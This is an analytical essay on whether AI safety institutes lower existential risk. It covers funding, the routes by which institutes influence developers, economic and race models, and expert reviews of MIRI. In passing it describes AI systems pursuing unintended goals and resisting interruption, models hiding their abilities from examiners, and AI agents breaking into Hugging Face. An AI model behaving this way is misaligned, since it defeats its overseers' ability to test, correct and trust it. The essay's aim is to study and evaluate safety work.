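# Whether AI Research Institutes Reduce Existential Risk from AI, and How to Judge Them

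## Institutes, existential risk and the problem of measuring impact

AI safety institutes are organisations that mainly produce research on preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. The oldest dates from 2000, and most are much younger. They include university centres, charities and government bodies. Many work on the risk that advanced AI could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. Private donors put more than half a billion dollars into AI safety in 2025 and expect to give far more in 2026. People still disagree about whether the research lowers the risk and how to tell if it does.

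### The risk and the research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three endpoints: extinction; irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of events, with no realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen even if people live in peace and material plenty. A disaster from which people can recover does not count as existential, however terrible it is.

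AI could lead to such an end by pursuing objectives that its makers did not intend. It can acquire them because companies train AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. A capable system may pursue almost any objective better with more resources, more freedom to act and no interruptions, so it may act to secure them even if it does not hate people. If people fail to notice or stop it in time, the damage could become irreparable. A system that works as intended could also lead to the same end if someone uses it to build a weapon, rival firms rush it into use, or institutions gradually hand over decisions until nobody can take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that many of these scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

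Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Safety research includes alignment, as well as ways to test systems, contain them if their aims turn out wrong, and govern the companies that build them. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Kinds of institute

At university centres, safety researchers hold academic posts. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was an early example and closed in 2024, while the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley remains active. Independent nonprofits depend on grants. They range from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of these organisations, to FAR.AI, which secured commitments of over $30 million during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). One of FAR.AI's backers is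 a fund supported by the AI companies' industry forum. The best-known government body is the UK AI Security Institute, and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Safety teams inside the frontier developers do much of the same research, so they are the natural comparison for institutes. They can study unreleased models with computing power that few charities could afford, and they work near the people who build the product. But their employer sets their priorities and decides what they may publish. An outside body can publish criticism that a company team would find awkward to make. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of company practice, gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

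### Staff and money

Nobody keeps a census of the field, but a rough count from organisations' websites found about 1,100 people working full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. The newer figure includes some company staff but omits a number of Chinese groups and many academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. It includes 10 technical staff at the Berkeley centre, whereas a member of the centre would have said 18.

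Figures for companies depend even more on how a safety job is defined. The same count puts the number at OpenAI at 25, while press reports have put it near 200. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed in March 2026 that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Funding is slightly better documented. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by Manifund, a platform that raises money for charitable projects, lists what the main grant-makers gave to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The figures are as of 1 November 2026, and many are best guesses from public information.

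| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders together | about $17m | about $53m |

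The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because several funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Its own figures, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), use narrower categories but also rise, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

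Several of these numbers are uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. Coefficient's public database omits a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The table also leaves out government budgets and companies' spending on their own teams, and it includes training and advocacy as well as research. China barely appears in the table. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety groups there have almost no money, largely because philanthropy rules make them hard to fund.

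Much of the growth depends on the financial success of the companies under study. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, discusses Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Redwood relies on money from Coefficient, whose chief executive expects the next wave of giving to follow the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written after Anthropic had listed, asks how likely the companies are to lose, say, 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter suggested 10 per cent but suspected the true figure was higher. Another thought the loss might matter less than it seems, since a crash would probably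 mean that AI had slowed down and safety funding was less urgent.

### Five routes of influence

Institutes do not build the systems they worry about, so they can lower the risk only by changing what other people do.

The most direct way for an institute to reduce risk is to develop a technique that AI companies adopt. A company tries the technique on its own models, then makes it part of how it trains or supervises them. Redwood's work on AI control, which aims to prevent damage even from a system with bad aims, might reduce risk this way. This approach fails if the technique degrades performance too much or stops working on stronger models. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, an essay on where donors should give, does not assume that protocols for current models will work on more capable ones.

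Model evaluations test what an AI model can do or tends to do. METR, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute run them. A worrying result can lead a developer to add safeguards or hold back a release, if somebody is willing to act on it.

Institutes that give policy advice try to influence the companies through governments, by proposing independent audits, transparency rules or export controls. This works only if officials want the advice and a law takes effect in time.

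Institutes also train people. MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, reports that 80 per cent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in the field. The programme is selective, so some of its fellows would surely have entered the field without it.

Ideas are the institutes' most far-reaching form of influence and the hardest to trace. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, credit the earliest institutes with concepts that researchers still use, including "alignment" and "corrigibility", a system's readiness to accept correction. Books can also bring ideas to politicians. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Representative Greg Casar's concern about extinction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. This is a sympathetic observer's account of one reader,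 whose concern may not change how he votes.

An institute's theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which its work is supposed to lower the risk. *'GiveWell for AI Safety'* sorts organisations by this chain instead of by discipline. "Guarding" groups create checks so that companies develop or release models only when it is safe, and "robustness" groups create the techniques that let a model pass those checks. Each kind of work depends on the other, because a check that no model can pass can at best delay development or release, and a company under no pressure may not use a good technique.

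### From a paper to a change in risk

Suppose an institute publishes a paper on a test that detects when AI models hide their abilities from examiners. The paper is an output. Two frontier developers add the test to their release checks, and one of them delays a model's release by three months to fix it. Those decisions are the outcome, meaning what other people did differently because of the paper. The impact is the resulting change in the chance of catastrophe, say a reduction of one in ten thousand over five years of releases.

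An assessor still has to ask what would have happened anyway. If one company's own team was a year away from sharing the same test with everyone, four of the five years of protection would have come without the institute. With the benefit spread evenly over the period, the institute's counterfactual impact is a fifth of one in ten thousand, or one in fifty thousand. In general:

counterfactual impact = P(catastrophe without the institute) − P(catastrophe with the institute)

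A company may also learn from the paper how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and use this to build a stronger model sooner. The harm from that capability spillover must be subtracted from the paper's benefit, so its net impact may be negative.

### An endpoint nobody can measure

The assessor in this example can count the paper and may be able to document the companies' decisions. The figure of one in ten thousand is invented, and more work would not make it measurable. A medical trial can compare deaths in two groups of patients, but there is no second planet to compare with ours, and extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it.

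Survival is also weak evidence of whether institutes reduce risk. Suppose one person believes that institutes have cut this century's risk from 10 per cent to 9, and another believes they have left it at 10. The chance of a century without catastrophe is 91 per cent if the first person is right and 90 per cent if the second is. Surviving the century therefore shifts the odds between the two beliefs by a factor of 0.91/0.90, or about 1.01. An observer who started out thinking the two equally likely would end the century giving the first belief a 50.3 per cent chance.

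Assessors fall back on intermediate quantities. Sienicki and Sienicki break one kind of catastrophe into steps: a hazardous process, real-world effects, spread, failure to intervene, civilisation-scale damage and failure to recover. Some steps can already be measured, for example by how often a test detects deception or how quickly operators can shut a system down. An institute can show that it has improved one of these measures. To show that it has lowered total risk, it must also argue that the step matters and that the same outcome won't remain possible by other paths.

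Grant-makers often use cruder measures of impact. Coefficient Giving treats the dollars it commits as a proxy for the good opportunities it is finding, but says that moving money is not the goal. Mowshowitz, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that because time was short, "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable."

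### Four claims in dispute

Those who think institutes can do much to reduce existential risk argue first that the problem is neglected. Only about a thousand people, they say, work on a problem that could decide everyone's future, so each additional researcher makes a large difference, and a few early thinkers have already shaped how governments and large companies talk about AI. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* makes this case from a donor's perspective, calling efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded", though directing such funds is Open Philanthropy's business. Neglect also shows only that there is room to help, not that the additional work reduces the risk.

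Others think the institutes are too weak or too late. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. They offer it as a way of thinking, since neither quantity has an agreed scale, but pessimists believe they can see the gap widening. Technical safety staff grew by about 21 per cent a year up to 2025, against a loose estimate of 30 to 40 per cent for people making AI more powerful. Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world within a few years and notes that organisations need time to hire and plan. It sees this as a reason to hurry, though a pessimist would see a reason to expect failure. The pessimists' argument depends heavily on whether the number of safety staff has to keep pace, because one cheap and reliable method could protect a very large system.

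A harsher view holds that institutes make matters worse by advertising the power of advanced AI, training people whom AI companies then hire, and producing research that makes dangerous products easier to sell. Campos and Schiff give the example of MIRI's founder introducing the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. The introduction happened, but the harm depends on whether DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere, and how much later.

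The last camp says nobody can know whether institutes reduce existential risk, because their effects are small and distant and could be good or bad. On this view, anyone who puts a number on those effects is guessing. Campos and Schiff give this some support when they observe that some of the field's concerns may materialize only in the future, which deprives it of feedback on which strategies work. The objection is strongest against measuring impact and weaker against measuring outcomes, because a company's decision to adopt a test can leave a record.

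### Lower risk and better lives

Whether an institute lowers existential risk is a question about a single probability. Whether advanced AI will be good for people depends on that probability and also on how life goes if the catastrophe never comes. With *p* as the chance of catastrophe:

expected welfare = (1 − *p*) × welfare without catastrophe + *p* × welfare after catastrophe

An institute that reduced *p* from 2 per cent to 1 per cent would have done something of great value, even if AI then left most people poorer and more closely watched. AI might also give people long and healthy lives in a world where *p* was always tiny and the institutes had almost nothing to reduce. The questions of existential risk and long-run human welfare overlap in the case of disempowerment. Welfare includes people's control over their own future as well as their health and income, so a rich and comfortable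 population that had permanently lost that control would have suffered both an existential loss and a loss of welfare.

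## Theoretical models of what more safety research achieves

Nobody can observe how much a piece of research changes existential risk, so some researchers have tried to deduce it from theoretical models. They make assumptions about how effort produces knowledge and how knowledge produces protection, then calculate the result. These models can show what would have to be true for a given amount of work to matter, and which unknown number the answer depends on, but they cannot show that institutes reduce the risk.

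### Problems of unknown difficulty

Alignment might need another thousand person-years of work, or a hundred thousand. In a series of posts from around 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt considered how to value extra work on problems whose difficulty people can hardly guess, such as building an economical fusion reactor or a machine superintelligence.

Someone this ignorant has no reason to think the solution likelier to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 years of labour than between 10,000 and 20,000. Each doubling of total effort then has the same chance of reaching it, and the expected benefit grows with the logarithm of the resources, as Cotton-Barratt argues it often should. Let *p* be the chance of success per doubling, *z* the total effort without the extra work, and *d* the extra work. Going from *z* to *z* + *d* covers log₂(1 + *d*/*z*) doublings, so:

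gain in the chance of success ≈ *p* × log₂(1 + *d*/*z*)

As an illustration, let *p* be 5 per cent and suppose that a field has put in 5,000 researcher-years. A new institute adds 50, or 1 per cent. That is 0.0144 of a doubling, and it raises the chance of success by about 0.07 percentage points, or one in 1,400. The same 50 researcher-years achieve much less in a larger field:

| Researcher-years without the institute | Gain from 50 more |
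|---|---|
| 500 | 0.69 percentage points |
| 5,000 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 |
| 50,000 | 0.007 |

The claim that neglected problems offer the best returns rests on this arithmetic. It covers only the chance of solving a problem, and the effect on the chance of catastrophe is smaller. If a solution would cut existential risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, raising the chance of a solution by 0.07 percentage points lowers the risk by less than 0.004 percentage points.

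The right value of *z* also depends on how much research other people will fund. Suppose that other funders would take the field from 5,000 researcher-years to 50,000 before anyone needed the solution. The institute's 50 researcher-years would then add 0.1 per cent to the final total, and its contribution would be a tenth of what the first calculation suggested. The institute might still help the field reach the solution sooner. Cotton-Barratt discusses such counterfactuals in a separate post.

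The logarithmic model cannot hold at every level of effort. If each doubling added 5 percentage points to the chance of success, twenty doublings would make success certain and a twenty-first would add nothing. The Global Priorities Project, which published the series, describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish it with fewer than 1,000 units, so the first doublings are useless on their own. Similarly, doubling a $1 million budget for vaccinating the world against a new disease would hardly help, but doubling a $100 billion budget might. If alignment needs experiments on very large models, a small field could spend years below such a threshold.

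Nobody has measured *p*. The number of people in AI safety organisations nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but no record shows whether the chance of success changed by 10 percentage points or not at all. The field has not agreed on what would count as solving the problem.

### Early and late work

The formula counts every hour of work equally, regardless of when it is done. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that timing matters a great deal, and that some reasons favour earlier work while others favour later work.

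Safety research is better targeted when it is done shortly before a danger arrives, because researchers know much more about the danger by then. People who work on it decades ahead may misjudge what form it will take, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. AI safety researchers in 2005 could not examine a modern language model, and some of their work concerned systems that nobody went on to build.

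Early work has a different advantage, which is that it can shape later work. A small change of direction at the start of a field takes little effort and can redirect decades of labour, whereas a late change means abandoning established institutions and training. Early workers can also improve their own skills and recruit others. If someone spends a year persuading two people to enter the field for ten years each, that year has produced twenty years of work, provided that the two would not have come anyway. Some research also has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the result of the last, so a hundred people working for one month cannot learn what ten people would learn from ten months of successive attempts.

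Ord concluded that, in the decade ending in 2024, people should put more effort into setting direction, improving themselves and growing the field. If advanced AI is now near, his argument favours direct work on existing systems, because a new training programme has less time to produce benefits that justify the effort. But the date is uncertain. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to predict it precisely and that this uncertainty should affect the whole portfolio of work. A field might then continue some long projects in case advanced AI arrives late, even while most of its staff work on current models.

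To use Ord's argument, an assessor would need to know how many hours of useful later work one hour of early work produces, excluding hours that would have happened anyway. No one has estimated this for AI safety. Without an estimate, the argument can justify both an institute that trains people and one that tests models.

### How much a society should spend

Economists can also ask what a reduction in risk would be worth. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4 per cent of its GDP to reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. US agencies value an average life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI; a companion paper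 examines whether its benefits justify the danger.

In his model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. A single extinction risk comes due at the end of a period, usually ten years. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth exactly the consumption it displaces, which gives:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the extinction risk, and *V* is the value of remaining life in years of current consumption. The elasticity *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Values that Jones regards as low give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8 per cent.

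His fuller calculation replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve, on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, money can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The optimal share is then 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time moves it a long way:

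| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the optimal share, since a smaller amount achieves the same reduction in risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The average optimum was 8.1 per cent of GDP, and the optimum was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

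The headline figures seem inconsistent with a direct calculation from the same inputs. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts a 1 per cent risk by a quarter. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but it costs about $85,000. The discrepancy appears to come from the units in the March 2025 version of the model, which values remaining life at 180 years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If so, the simulations have the same flaw. Spending on the baseline scale would be worth its cost only if the risk were considerably larger, the spending reduced it much more effectively, or the calculation included future people.

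Nobody has measured how effectively spending on safety research reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99 per cent of the removable risk. In his baseline, the $1.85 billion that the main grant-makers expected to give in 2026, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of US GDP, would lower extinction risk by only about one in 4.5 million. In Cotton-Barratt's model, by contrast, the first doublings of a small field are worth as much as later doublings that cost thousands of times more. The models reach such different conclusions about institutes because Jones and Cotton-Barratt each assumed how returns change with spending, and neither had data to base that choice on.

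### Safety research that runs on the developer's computers

Computing power is a frontier developer's main input, and safety research competes for it with other uses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with an AI able to automate all software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. At any moment:

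hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, defined here as a permanent loss of human control over AI. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard of the current AI model and every later one.

Suppose a regulator promises to keep the hazard under a ceiling and to limit any delay to 12 months so that a rival does not overtake. In Gan's scenario, without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it must be halved about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, so the developer needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

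He also constructs a policy that works at 0.69 times the assumed productivity. The developer spends a year on safety research alone, while its stock of computers quadruples. It then repeats the original development path, which now takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and gives the rest to safety. At that productivity the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot say whether both promises are possible.

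These percentages are based on other people's guesses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if development continued at full speed and about 40 per cent if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treats the improvement as the effect of a 12-month pause and infers that each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. He acknowledges that nobody has measured this number. If it were zero, slowing down could do harm, because the developer would spend longer operating dangerous models without learning anything. One set of limits on computing use would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

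The result also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it became obsolete as models grew stronger, the policy of learning first would succeed only if research were more productive than assumed.

The model does not include outside institutes, but they could affect its results in two ways. First, they could develop methods that make the developer's own research more productive. Over 18 months at the usual allocation, a method that raised productivity by 10 per cent would cut the final AI model's hazard by about 14 per cent. An institute that only ran a few more experiments of the same kind would add almost nothing, because the developer has so much more computing power. Second, institutes could help to measure how much protection a technique provides and whether it still works on a stronger AI model, though they would need access to the models. If a regulator could rule out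 any productivity below the assumed value, customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five years' service instead of 13 per cent.

The companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also delays better models and keeps the computers used for development from becoming available to customers sooner. In the baseline, the computing power for a little extra safety research now should come from customers if they would use more than 63.5 per cent of computing power once development was complete, and from capability research if they would use less.

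In Gan's model, if customers give up 11.5 per cent of the value of their service during the takeoff period, the chance of catastrophe can fall from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent, provided that most of the extra safety work comes early. Gan notes that Anthropic spent at least 73 per cent of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, a share at which his model favours slowing capability research. That figure includes free users and internal use, however, so the share spent on research could be low enough to reverse that conclusion.

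For an institute without frontier computing power, the most important assumption in Gan's model is that half of the developer's ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power. His example is what the developer learns from studying models already in use. The other half has steeply diminishing returns, and doubling the computing power devoted to safety speeds up total learning by only about a fifth. If much of the learning really does need no dedicated computing power, outsiders with good access could do some of it, unless it depends on the developer's private records. Gan chose one half for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual share.

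He also allows for capability spillover, where safety research speeds up development. Across 13 versions of the technology, the regulator's uncertainty mattered most when spillover was possible. In one case, knowing in advance whether spillover would occur removed a worst-case error of 5.9 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe, while knowing whether safety research was weak removed none of it. An institute could therefore help by finding out which safety techniques cause spillover. At present, even estimates of how much computing goes to safety research are rough. Anthropic based its estimate of about 6 per cent of its research computing on staff labels for a single week.

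### When developers spend the gain on speed

Gan assumes that the developer obeys the rule. Without a rule, a company that learns to build safer systems may use the added safety margin to move faster. Gan traces research on this temptation to models of AI races such as *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of ability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. More care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

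Take two teams that know each other's ability, with the leader ahead by *Δ*. If the leader takes care *s*, the rival can win by taking slightly less than *s* − *Δ*. It will prefer to lose safely as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *Δ*. Rearranging gives:

most care the leader can afford = *Δ* / *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a care level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If neither team has a lead, neither takes any care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, better information about the teams' abilities can also increase it, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners.

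Safety research could affect this race in two ways, with opposite results. If an institute finds a technique that halves the speed a team loses for each unit of care, the lead of 0.2 allows twice as much care, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to 20. Such a technique corresponds to an alignment method that no longer makes a product slower or less capable.

Now suppose the institute finds a technique that protects everyone automatically, so that even a team taking no care has a 10 per cent chance of a safe result. Trying to overtake is then less risky for the rival, and the leader must reduce its own care from 0.4 to about 0.29 to deter it. The overall chance of a safe result is then 36 per cent, so the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 64 per cent. The technique reduces the chance of disaster below 60 per cent only if the automatic protection exceeds 25 per cent. These figures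 are illustrative extensions of the race model, but they show how developers can give up more safety for speed than a new technique provides.

Real companies also answer to customers, staff and courts, which may make them more careful than the teams in the model. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of care slows them down, or how much less careful they become when a new technique makes their systems safer. An institute could learn something about this by recording whether developers that adopt its work keep their other safeguards in place, and whether they release their next system sooner.

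The type of regulation affects whether better safety research mainly speeds up development or lowers risk. Under the hazard ceiling in Gan's first paper, a developer at the limit may advance faster whenever its safety knowledge improves. The monthly hazard stays at the ceiling, but total exposure falls because the developer spends fewer months there. Development under the ceiling runs 12 months late at the assumed productivity of safety research, and 25 months late at half that productivity. If the regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power, the dates stay the same and better safety research lowers the risk.

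## Expert review of an institute's research

Donors who cannot measure how much safety research lowers the risk can still ask experts to read it. The experts can check whether a proof holds or an experiment supports its conclusion, and give their opinion on whether the work matters. MIRI has received unusually detailed public reviews of this kind, and the verdicts depended heavily on which experts the funder asked.

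### The case against the Singularity Institute

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity assessor GiveWell, explained why it did not recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. The institute hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI far more intelligent than humans, with goals that would be good for them. Karnofsky objected to this theory and to how the institute was run.

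He thought the plan would probably fail even with good execution by the institute. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred highly qualified people had checked the argument that an AI's goals were safe. His reason was that complicated plans tend to fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out routes and displays them but does not drive the car. An agent, in contrast, acts on its own conclusions. He argued that even a very powerful AI could work as a tool, and that people could use it to study the safety of agents before building any. The institute's early theory would then be obsolete. The theory might also become irrelevant if specialised AI systems changed the world gradually, since nobody could foresee which problems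 would matter by then.

His organisational criteria do not depend on any of these arguments and could apply to almost any research institute. He looked for achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as awards or commercially useful inventions, and for endorsements from people with relevant expertise. The institute had famous supporters, including investor Peter Thiel and inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no public statement in which either endorsed its specific arguments. He wanted the institute to have feedback loops, so that it could try something, see the result and adjust. He also wanted it to set goals precise enough that any failure to meet them would be clear, and to explain properly in public how it had lost $118,000 to theft in 2009.

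Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, accepted much of the organisational criticism. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and admitted that it had hardly tried to get endorsements. It had since won court judgments against the two former employees who took the money, and had tightened its financial controls. But he doubted that research on events perhaps thirty years away could ever have quick feedback, and he thought commercial products would distract staff from their mission. He explained that the institute had spent most of its time building a movement because until recently it had lacked the money and the mathematicians for a serious research team.

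The two sides did not settle their dispute over tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, replied that a tool could be dangerous in ways its users would not notice, and that building a safe one would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful, so even if six teams cautiously built tools, a seventh might build an agent. Companies have since built agents, as he expected. That counts against relying on tools alone, but it does not show that the institute's theory would make agents safe.

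### Why experts had not endorsed it

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and had come to advocate work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his most important question had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons not to worry and were not bothering to argue.

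His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains why he gave up that guess. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular argument against those concerns. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. It attracted a great deal of favourable attention, though Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it because its message was close to the institute's. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a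 safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 strengthened his new view.

He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, because the risk combined technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science. He also thought nobody had clearly considered these questions more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. If so, the missing endorsements had told him little. Experts' silence is good evidence against an idea when somebody's job is to check such ideas, as with a new cancer drug. Otherwise, experts may say nothing about an idea whether it is sound or not.

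Karnofsky also relaxed his demand for feedback loops, though he still thought them powerful and believed that much of the effective altruism movement gave them too little weight. In the history of philanthropy, he had found many cases in which people seemed to achieve a great deal mainly through reasoning and foresight. He recognised that this history favours successes because people tend to forget the failures, and he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

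His view of the problem's importance had changed most. An institute can be right about a danger and still do research that does little to reduce it, so Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research separately.

### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy work from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent three finished papers, one draft and one unpublished result. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff, whose work better indicated what further recruits might contribute. It also left out older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers.

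All five pieces belonged to Agent Foundations, a programme to find mathematical principles for a highly reliable reasoning system. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to settle. For example, a system may need to estimate how likely an unproved conjecture is to be true. The fifth paper was about how a computer system can reason reliably about programs similar or identical to itself.

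The four technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Two of them read each of the four written pieces. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Two outsiders reviewed each of three pieces, but only one reviewed the paper on self-reference, because few people had the right background. (That makes seven reviews, although there were eight outside reviewers.) No outsider saw the unpublished result, which MIRI wanted to keep confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed it after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's programme and how it might make advanced AI safer. The advisors and the officers responsible for the grant then met for a day to compare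 their impressions.

The outside reviewers helped judge how much technical progress MIRI had made. The advisors considered both that progress and whether success would do much to reduce the risk from AI.

Both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive overall. The paper on self-reference was an exception, since its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The draft received very mixed reviews. The advisors' discussion suggested that the reviewed work was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would have been considerably more productive.

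Comparing MIRI's 2015 spending of $1.65 million with the much lower cost of a graduate student does not measure MIRI's cost-effectiveness. The reviewers saw five pieces of work, chosen partly to represent newer staff, and the budget also paid for everything else MIRI did.

The advisors generally doubted that solving the programme's problems would be crucial to reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's language models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Some still thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them effectively. Open Philanthropy considered its conclusion about the research's relevance particularly tentative. MIRI later doubted that its own research could succeed in time.

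### A verdict the institute had predicted

Before the reviews began, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed. It thought they would need much more discussion with its staff than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the unfavourable reviews were only weak evidence about whether it had made such progress.

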